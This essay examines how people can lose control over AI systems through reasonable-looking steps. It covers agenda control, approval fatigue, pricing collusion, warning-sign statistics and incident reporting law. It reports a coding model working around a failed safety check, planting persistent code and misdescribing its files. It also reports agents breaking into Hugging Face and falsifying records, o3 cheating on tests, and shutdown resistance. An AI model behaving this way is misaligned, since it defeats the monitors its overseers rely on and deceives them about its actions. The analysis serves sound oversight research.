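Once people looked at the break-ins of 2026, they could see that something had gone wrong, because the agents had done things that were plainly not part of their task. People can also lose control without any such event, even when every choice a system makes is one that a sensible person might have made. To conclude from such choices that people are still in charge is to repeat the mistake some writers made about move 37, which was to judge control by how a choice looks.

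### Influence that shrinks by reasonable steps

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence without any AI system rebelling. They think economies and governments serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. Another reason, which they think may matter more, is that these institutions need people. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and a government that depends on its citizens' taxes and its soldiers' obedience has to keep them reasonably content. States funded by oil revenue need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them.

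If AI systems did most of the work, states would need their citizens less. This could happen without anyone planning it. A company that has people check every decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't, so it must let AI make decisions too or lose customers. A politician might ask an AI system which law to pass, then how to write it, and later what the existing law says. Elections would still take place, but voters' wishes would have less and less effect on what the government did. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this could happen even while each AI system correctly followed its instructions.

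They also doubt that one institution could make up for the failure of another. If the state taxed AI companies and supported citizens who no longer earned wages, those citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

This is a forecast, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Kulveit and colleagues' largest claim, that the loss would be permanent and could lead to human extinction, depends on AI replacing people in almost every role. A smaller claim, that people can lose influence through decisions that each made sense, assumes much less, and researchers can already test parts of it.

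### Choosing freely from three

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, proposes a way to measure such a loss using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a question by agreeing. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux would track which coalitions are decisive, how small the minimal ones are, and whether their members are people or AI systems.

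Take a committee of five people that decides by majority, so any three of them can settle a question. AI could reduce human influence over its decisions in three ways:

- **Human disenfranchisement:** The organisation automates the work of two members and removes their seats. Two people can now decide.
- **AI enfranchisement:** Six AI systems join the committee. All five people keep their votes, but the six systems can now outvote them.
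- **Agenda control:** The committee keeps its five human members, but an AI system selects the proposals they see. Anyone counting votes would notice no change.

In the model, the erosion ends when a single minimal coalition decides everything. A human dictator would also fit that description, so the coalition's membership matters as well as its size.

In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control "practically invisible", because people never learn about the options the system left out. Suppose the delivery manager needs a new depot. Her AI system finds 100 possible sites and shows her three. She visits all three and picks the one she likes best. Nobody pressures her, and she could reject them all.

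If the system has chosen the three sites she would have ranked highest, she gets her favourite of the whole 100. If its criteria have nothing to do with hers, the shortlist is as good as random from her point of view. The best of $k$ random options out of $n$ has an average rank of

$$\frac{n+1}{k+1} = \frac{101}{4} \approx 25$$

so she can expect to end up with about her 25th choice. If the system prefers exactly what she dislikes, she gets her 98th. She chooses just as freely in each case, and the firm's records will say that a person made the decision.

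Narrowing 100 sites to one takes about 6.6 units on the logarithmic measure from Ashby's law. The shortlist accounts for 5.1 of them, or roughly three-quarters, so she did only about a quarter of the choosing.

The three sites may all look sensible, so studying them more closely won't help her. She has to look at sites the system left out. If the site she picked would rank 25th among all 100 by her own preferences, the 24 she would have liked better are all among the 97 she never saw. Looking at ten of those 97 at random would give her a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 24.

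Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. The override rate is hard to interpret alone because it would fall if the advice improved, but also if people stopped checking it or no longer saw the alternatives.

### Watching without stepping in

People may fail to override a machine even when they are looking at the problem. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes experiments at Volvo Cars in which people supervised a car that drove itself very reliably around a test track. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved aside to reveal either a garbage bag or a balloon made to look like a stationary car. In the two experiments where the car would not brake by itself, the researchers had told all 76 drivers about the car's limits and their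 duty to step in. Even so, 21 of them (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) studied the same 76 drives in more detail in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no difference. Only drivers who reported high trust in the car crashed, and 95% of those who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. The car's half hour of faultless driving had apparently influenced them more than the instructions had.

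The drivers rated their trust after the event, so some who crashed may have used the rating to explain why they hadn't acted. The safety driver in the back may also have made waiting feel safe. People might react sooner on a public road, though they would also have had far longer than 30 minutes to get used to the car.

Approving a computer's actions one by one can become a habit too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show whether users check them carefully. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped only 143 of these commands (13.6%). They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

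An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and human reviewers caught only six that it missed. Anthropic has since replaced human approval with the check as the default for many customers. The company was testing its own product, and the testers had little at stake because they weren't working on their own code. Still, the change is probably sensible because the gap is so large. It is also an example of people handing over a set of decisions because a machine makes better ones, which is how Kulveit and colleagues expect human influence to shrink.

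Users are much more critical of the agent's plans, rejecting 39% of them. They seem to pay attention to what the agent plans to do and leave the individual commands to it. In Chin and colleagues' terms, they keep control at one level while giving it up at another.

A person who approves everything may still take the blame when something goes wrong. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* quotes the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, who calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

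### High prices without an agreement

A careful reviewer would have spotted the dangerous commands. In other cases, there is nothing to spot in any single decision. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had pricing programs compete in a simulated market, usually two at a time. The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each one kept a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ of the long-run profit from charging price $a$ when the recent prices were $s$. After every round it updated one entry:

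$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit just earned, $s'$ is the new set of recent prices, $\alpha$ sets how fast the program learns, and $\delta$ sets how much future profit counts. The last term lets a program learn that a price cut that raises profit today can reduce it later.

Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could not communicate, but they learned to charge well above the competitive level, where prices would settle if each firm did its best against the other in a single round. Their prices were somewhat below what a monopolist would charge. If one program cut its price, the other responded with low prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to the old level.

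A made-up example shows why this works. Suppose two shops each earn 10 a round at the high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns 15 that round, then 5 in each of the three rounds of punishment that follow. It earns 30 over the four rounds, when it would have earned 40 by keeping the high price.

An inspector who looked at the prices one at a time would find nothing odd, because many shops charge high prices and a price cut meant as punishment looks like a sale. Antitrust policy typically targets explicit agreements, and these programs never made one. High prices alone would not prove collusion, because a program that had failed to learn to price well might also overcharge. Calvano and colleagues instead find evidence of collusion in the pattern of punishment followed by a return to high prices, which appears only over many rounds.

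The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning, so it is less clear how much their collusion matters in a real market. The collusion also weakened as the number of competitors rose, though it remained substantial with three or four.

Language models adapt much faster. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) discusses experiments by Fish and colleagues in which language models reached prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested a market where high prices should be harder to maintain, because the sellers offer identical goods and the cheapest gets all the customers. Most conventional learning programs ended up close to the competitive price there.

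The language models' prices depended on how the researchers connected them to the market. Models that saw the full price history, including the rival's prices, and set a new price every round could keep prices high. Other models saw a summary of past results and revised their pricing only every 25 rounds. When these models competed against copies of themselves, prices moved towards the competitive level. When the researchers mixed different set-ups, one model sometimes kept its price high while the other learned to price just below it and take the customers. Bichler and colleagues conclude that reading a model's prompt and testing the model itself is not enough to predict its prices.

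High prices may be fragile in real markets, where sellers differ from one another. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that high prices are harder to sustain when one agent is less patient than the other, because the less patient agent has more to gain from undercutting.

Whether anyone loses control in such a market depends on whose goals we consider. The sellers want profit and get it. But shoppers pay more, and a government can no longer rely on competition to keep prices down, even though every program works as intended.

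### Safe steps on a dangerous path

*AI Can Chart a Course to Disaster Faster Than Humans Can Notice* (Peiris, 2026), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, makes a similar argument about Payne's simulated nuclear crises. According to Peiris, the models' safety rules worked as designed, so no single move was concerning, but the overall direction of play was. The rules apply to individual steps and don't cover where those steps are leading.

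Payne was studying the models' strategy, and the claim about safety rules is Peiris's own interpretation. That interpretation is hard to accept for this game because a nuclear strike is alarming even as a single move. But *AI as Strategist* (2026) gives some support to the broader concern. It reports experiments suggesting that even models aware of the risk of escalation can be drawn into escalating moves and countermoves.

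Peiris's other main example is more convincing. A developer at Anthropic asked a model to move some code. An automated check that reviewed the model's commands then went down, and the model could not finish without it. At first the model rephrased the command and tried again, as many people would. It then put its commands inside scripts, searched for obscure loopholes and tried to change the system's configuration. After about 70 steps and 25 different workarounds, it tried to plant code in the developer's personal settings, where the code would have stayed for later sessions.

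The developer noticed and asked what the model was doing. It replied that the files it had created were "blocked or benign", although one of them was a script for running any command without safety checks. The last steps were clearly out of bounds, unlike the first, and someone who had just accepted one workaround might easily have accepted the next.

Limiting the size of each change doesn't limit the total change. Suppose the delivery planner is allowed to reduce the vans' safety margin by 2% a week without asking. If it does so every week for a year, the margin will fall to $0.98^{52}$, or about 35%, of what it was.

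Peiris thinks this problem is still unsolved, because monitors that watch whole sequences need a list of dangers in advance, and a capable agent can invent a route that nobody listed. Some limits don't need such a list, though. The manager can set a minimum safety margin that applies whatever steps the planner takes. Claude Code's automated check returns decisions to the user after it has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session, whatever the agent was attempting. Such a rule might have ended the Anthropic episode early, but only if something other than the broken check had been counting.

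Ordinary behaviour in a test beforehand is weak reassurance too, since models can behave differently when they recognise one.

### When delegation is a form of control

People often delegate because it gets them more of what they want. A passenger in a driverless taxi chooses the destination and would gain nothing from approving every turn. Boudreaux says AI has increased his agency because he can now build apps and simulations he never expected to be able to make. Handing over a decision is an exercise of control if people do it willingly and can take the decision back.

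This is a good objection if the person can tell when to take the decision back. The taxi passenger can, because a wrong destination is obvious. The manager with three depot sites can't unless she looks at some of the other sites, and the Volvo drivers who crashed didn't realise in time that they had to act.

Taking a decision back also has to be possible in practice. Claude Code's users can turn off the automated check whenever they like, but they would then be relying on human review, which missed most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. Boudreaux adds that people may lose the skills they need, and that removing AI from many connected decisions could be very costly. Airlines address the loss of skills by encouraging pilots to fly by hand from time to time, according to The Straits Times. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making.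 The delivery manager could do this by having her staff plan the routes themselves one day a month. If the parcels arrive late, she will know she depends on the planner more than she thought.

Competition can make delegation irreversible even when each firm is free to stop, because a firm that went back to human decisions might lose its customers to rivals that did not. All of them might then keep delegating even if they would all prefer to stop. The people affected, such as the shoppers who pay the higher prices, may also never have agreed to the delegation. In both cases, a rule that binds every firm can restore a choice that no single firm or shopper has. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes decisions. Such a rule would stop firms from gaining an advantage by removing people, but those people would still need the time,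 information and skill to disagree with the machine.

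## How strong a warning sign is an unfamiliar strategy?

An unfamiliar strategy is an imperfect warning sign. AlphaGo made a strange choice while DeepMind stayed in control, and people can lose control without seeing any strange choices. An imperfect sign can still be useful, as a smoke alarm is even though it misses some fires and goes off for burnt toast. How much to trust the sign depends on how often it appears when people are losing control and how often it appears when they are not.

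### How much a sign should change an estimate

Dividing the first of those rates by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often a sign appears when a hypothesis is true than when it is false. To update an estimate, write it as odds and multiply by the ratio:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{false})}$$

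Suppose, using invented figures, that 1% of AI systems are pursuing something unauthorised, and that unfamiliar choices appear in 50% of those systems and 20% of the others. Unfamiliar choices are then 2.5 times as likely in a system with an unauthorised aim. Seeing one raises the odds that a system has such an aim from 1:99 to 2.5:99, which is a chance of about 2.5%.

A better sign might be that a system knowingly exceeds its authorised scope. Suppose 40% of the systems with an unauthorised aim do this, and 1% of the sound ones, perhaps once, under pressure to finish a task. The ratio is now 40 and the chance rises to about 29%. Counting 10,000 imaginary systems gives the same results:

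| Sign | Systems with an unauthorised aim (100) | Sound systems (9,900) | Chance of an unauthorised aim, given the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar choices | 50 | 1,980 | 50 / 2,030 ≈ 2.5% |
| Knowingly exceeding scope | 40 | 99 | 40 / 139 ≈ 29% |

Even after the stronger sign, the system is probably sound, because sound systems are much more common. If 10% of systems had an unauthorised aim, the chance that a system had one would be about 22% after the weaker sign and 82% after the stronger one.

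The ratio also depends on how the system was trained. Nearly every program that learns by self-play makes choices that people wouldn't, whatever its aims, so for these programs the ratio is close to 1 and the sign is almost useless. A system trained only to imitate people seldom makes such choices. If they appeared in just 2% of sound imitators and still in 50% of unsound ones, the ratio would be 25, and the chance that an imitator making them is unsound would rise to about 20%. As more systems learn by reinforcement, unfamiliar choices become a weaker sign.

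Knowingly exceeding scope is the stronger warning sign, but it is weaker evidence if sound systems also do it. All five models in the AI Security Institute's hacking tests sometimes tried to cheat. If 10% of sound systems knowingly exceeded their scope, the ratio would fall to 4 and the chance to about 4%. Even then, a system that exceeds its scope has already done something its operators did not allow, while an unfamiliar choice within scope matters only for what it might reveal about the system.

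A sound system that makes one unfamiliar choice will probably make many, as AlphaGo did, so such choices from one system are not independent evidence. Someone who saw ten of them and multiplied by 2.5 ten times would count the same evidence repeatedly, and would conclude too readily that the system almost certainly had an unauthorised aim.

Not seeing one of these signs is weak reassurance, because many systems with an unauthorised aim show neither. With the original figures, the chance that a system has such an aim falls from 1% to about 0.6% if it makes no unfamiliar choices, and by about the same amount if it never knowingly exceeds its scope.

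### The chatbots that stopped using English

In 2017, researchers at Facebook trained two programs to negotiate over books, hats and balls. Each program had its own point values for the items and had to infer the other's from the conversation. If they reached no deal within ten rounds, both got nothing. Facebook's own account, *Deal or no deal*, describes how the programs first learned to imitate human negotiators and then practised by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on the deal.

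When both programs kept learning from each other, their messages drifted away from English. One wrote "balls have zero to me to me" and kept repeating "to me". At the end of July, news outlets reported that Facebook had scrambled to shut down programs that had invented their own language. An Australian television channel called the episode an "artificial intelligence emergency", according to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017).

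Facebook's chat programs drifted away from English because "there was no reward to sticking to English language," as the researcher Dhruv Batra was quoted saying in The Week's *Facebook shuts down experiment after AI invents own language*. Facebook's researchers fixed the problem by letting only one program learn while the other stayed the same, and by also training the learner to produce humanlike language. Reports differ on whether they "shut down" anything, but according to The Independent, they ended the chats because they wanted programs that could talk to people, not because they panicked. The research paper, *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), had mentioned the need to avoid diverging from human language weeks before the headlines.

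Ryan Lowe, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, told The Register that this kind of drift away from English was "a very general phenomenon". A terse code is often more efficient than English for programs that communicate with each other. If programs drift whenever nothing rewards them for using English, whether or not they have an unauthorised aim, the likelihood ratio is about 1, and the garbled messages should not have changed anyone's estimate of whether these programs had such an aim.

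The programs had also learned a trick that was more relevant to control and much easier for people to recognise. They sometimes pretended to want an item that was worthless to them, then gave it up as if making a concession. No one had programmed them to do this. It was a kind of deception, but people regularly do the same when they bargain, and nothing in the task forbade it.

### Seven indicators and five levels

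Most published lists of warning signs focus on behaviour like deception and leave out unfamiliar strategies. For example, 80,000 Hours' *Early warning signs that AI systems might seek power* lists resisting shutdown, seeking more resources and hiding intentions. It calls the evidence so far "far from conclusive".

The most detailed scheme comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapted a method that intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to anticipate attacks. It separates indicators, which are things to watch for, from indications, which are documented cases of them. They propose seven indicators:

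| Indicator | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursuing unwanted goals while appearing to comply |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable people, or working with other AI systems to get round human control |
| Deception | Systematically creating false beliefs in people |
| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, tools or human help beyond the permitted limits |
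| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing a goal that looked right in training but is not the intended one |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually losing safe behaviour over time in use |

An unfamiliar strategy alone matches none of these. It comes closest to goal misgeneralisation, for which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues would look for systems that reach their stated objective through "harmful or unintended methods", including specification gaming. But goal misgeneralisation requires a wrong goal, and AlphaGo's goal was the right one, so move 37 does not qualify, even though "unintended" could be read loosely to cover any method the designers had not thought of.

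Above a baseline of normal operation, the scheme has five warning levels:

| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies pointing to the same indicator |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across deployments, or two indicators together |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, or measurable harm |
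| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrections that don't work, and harm at scale |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to come gradually, so they want policymakers to agree on responses before a crisis. They found that policymakers knew much less about the risk than researchers did, and hoped a familiar kind of scale would help. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *An AI Loss of Control “Warning Shot”* (2026), Verma explains that the step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation.

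The levels are hard to apply to the attack on Hugging Face, which came five months later. OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access, worked together to get round human control and gamed their objective. Those three indicators, together with the measurable harm, point to level 4. But OpenAI could stop the agents, so by Verma's explanation the attack was at most level 3. The agents were also taking a test, which suggests level 1, although the company they attacked was real. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues decline to say which level the world has reached. They also warn that dangers may arise in ways nobody foresaw, and that systems may already be in wide use by the time level 4 is reached.

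Some of their evidence is also weaker than the names of the indicators suggest. They list the shutdown experiments under self-preservation, though unclear instructions better explained the behaviour in the later re-test. Under goal misgeneralisation, they include a study that found security flaws in about 12% of more than 7,700 files of AI-written code. They note that models inherit such flaws from public training code. This is a real problem, but it comes from copying people too closely.

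### Which signs have to occur together

A list of signs doesn't settle how much they mean in combination. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, borrow an idea from criminology, where some theories explain harmful conduct by motivation, ability and weak control occurring together. They give each AI model a score:

$$\text{LoC} = M \times C \times E$$

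$M$ is misaligned motive, which covers curiosity, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI over people, and sycophancy (seeking approval at the expense of truth or safety). $C$ is the capability to do harm, measured by how well the model works alone, how well it hacks, and what it knows that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. $E$ is the ability to evade monitoring, from recognising that a monitor is present to sabotaging it. Each factor is an average of its parts and runs from 0 to 1.

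Because the score multiplies the factors, it is low when any one of them is near zero, even if another is high. A model with $M = 0.4$, $C = 0.6$ and $E = 0.4$ would score 0.096. If developers reduced $E$ to 0.1, the score would fall to 0.024, even though the model's motives hadn't changed. AlphaGo would score almost zero however odd its moves were, because it could do little except play Go.

The closest thing to an unfamiliar strategy in this framework is curiosity, which Huang and colleagues define as exploring beyond the assigned task or authorised scope. An unfamiliar method within that scope would therefore not count. One of their two tests of curiosity is odd, because a model scores as riskier the more often it asks for clarification of an ambiguous request, which most supervisors would want it to do.

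Huang and colleagues tested the framework on 13 models, which scored between 0.06 and 0.17. They then ran the models through 400 simulated cases, such as one in which an agent is short of memory and could shut down another program to get more. A case counted as a failure only if the model completed the harmful action and a monitoring model did not catch it. A model's score predicted its average failure rate well, with a correlation of 0.84 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). For individual types of scenario, the correlation was 0.57.

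Comparing GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro supports the idea that warning signs matter in combination. The two had similar capabilities, but Gemini was better at evading monitoring and failed more often. Noticing a monitor is a poor warning sign by itself, because most models were good at recognising when they were being monitored, with an average of 0.71, but far fewer acted on it, and the average for sabotage was 0.21.

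The correlation is weaker evidence about real loss of control than it looks. Each scenario combined a motive, a capability and a form of evasion from the same list that the score uses, so some agreement was built in. In one published example, the model's instructions told it to hide a copy of a malicious program, so the model was partly following instructions when it "failed". Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they validated the score only in simulations, because nobody can safely stage a real loss of control.

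Their results may be more useful for deciding where to look. When they trained one model only on its weakest points and told the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect, the failure rate fell from 32% to 22%, and the model lost little general ability.

### What the law counts as an incident

California's SB 53, a 2025 law covering developers of the largest AI models, requires them to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which lists four kinds:

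- someone gains access to a model's weights (the connection strengths it learned) without permission, or alters or removes them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident;
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury;
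- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The last kind excludes behaviour in a test designed to elicit it. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The law doesn't define "loss of control". An unfamiliar strategy would count only if it caused severe harm or involved this kind of deception. The attack on Hugging Face caused no known injuries, so it might not count unless the agents' falsified records met the fourth condition.

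The EU's voluntary code of practice treats loss of control as a risk that developers must assess, and its reporting rules depend on harm. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives a developer two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach, but an odd, harmless strategy would not.

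The code also defines a "near miss", in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. An unfamiliar strategy could lead to one, for example if an AI system invented a new way to run a power station and an operator stopped it just before a blackout. But under the reporting rules, data on near misses is submitted as part of a report on a serious incident, so the regulator might never learn of a near miss that no serious incident followed.

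It makes sense for these laws to ignore unfamiliar strategies, since regulators could not read a report every time a program surprised someone. The drawback is that most of the events they do count involve damage that has already been done. California will publish anonymised summaries of incidents each year from 2027. These will help people estimate how often serious incidents happen, but they won't show how often the same behaviour occurs in systems that cause no trouble, which is also needed to calculate a likelihood ratio.

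### Why watch for unfamiliar strategies anyway

A weak sign can still be worth watching if it comes early and is easy to check. For example, OpenAI's racing boat went in circles, which exposed a bad reward that the score had hidden. This happened in a video game, where a mistake did little harm.

In the invented example from earlier, reviewing all 2,030 systems that made unfamiliar choices would find 50 with an unauthorised aim, or one for every 41 reviews, if every review gave the right answer. Checking systems at random would take 100 reviews for each one found. At ten minutes a review, finding each such system would take about 7 hours instead of 17. Shutting down all 2,030 would be far more disruptive, because 1,980 of them are sound, so an unfamiliar strategy justifies a closer look but not alarm.

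Unfamiliar strategies also make it harder for people to check a system's work, even if its aims are right. A doctor can spot a mistake in a familiar treatment because she has seen hundreds like it, but her experience helps much less with a dose that nobody gives. Facebook's researchers had the same difficulty when they could no longer decipher their programs' negotiations. Those negotiations posed no danger, but the messages would have been just as hard to read if they had.

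The problem grows when strange choices become routine. The delivery manager can ask why her planner chose an odd route if this happens once a month, but if it happens 50 times a day and the parcels always arrive, she will probably stop asking. A route chosen for a bad reason will then be hard to tell from the rest. The share of a system's choices that its supervisors can't assess is therefore worth tracking, because it measures how well people can oversee the system. A rise is a reason to add independent checks before anything has gone wrong.

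### Questions to ask about a strange choice

When a system does something unexpected, four questions help to separate a clever solution from a control problem.

1. **Was it permitted?** Someone with authority over the task should answer this, and should also consider people outside it, such as the stranger who lost a place at the gym. If the rules don't cover the choice, the owner needs to decide whether to allow it in future. If the system recognised a limit and went past it, that is much more serious than a gap in the rules.
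2. **Does the result serve the purpose?** The answer has to come from something other than the score the system was trying to raise. The delivery manager should telephone a few customers, since her planner writes the delivery records.
3. **Does the behaviour vanish when someone clarifies the instructions?** In the re-test, shutdown resistance did, which pointed to confusion, but o3's cheating did not. A change for the better is only partly reassuring, since Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite research by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being evaluated. It therefore helps to vary the wording and to check ordinary work as well as tests.
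4. **Can people stop it?** They have to notice the behaviour in time, have a way to interrupt it, and be able to repair what it has already done. It is safer to find this out in a drill than during an incident.

The answers differ a great deal between cases that all surprised people:

| Case | Permitted? | Served the purpose? | Vanished after clarification? | Could people stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
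| Move 37 | Yes | Yes | Nothing to correct | Yes |
| Facebook's garbled messages | Yes, nothing required English | No, people couldn't read them | Yes, after a change in training | Yes |
| o3's cheating on METR's tests | No | No | No | Yes |
| The attack on Hugging Face | No | No | Some agents already recognised the limit | Yes, but OpenAI took 11 days to notice |

The answers to these questions are stronger evidence than the unfamiliar choice that prompts them. Suppose, again with invented figures, that someone checks whether the choice was permitted in each of the 2,030 flagged systems. It was not permitted for 30 of the 50 systems with an unauthorised aim (60%) and about 59 of the 1,980 sound ones (3%). A system that fails this check therefore has about a one in three chance of having an unauthorised aim. The unfamiliar choice alone had raised that chance only from 1% to 2.5%.
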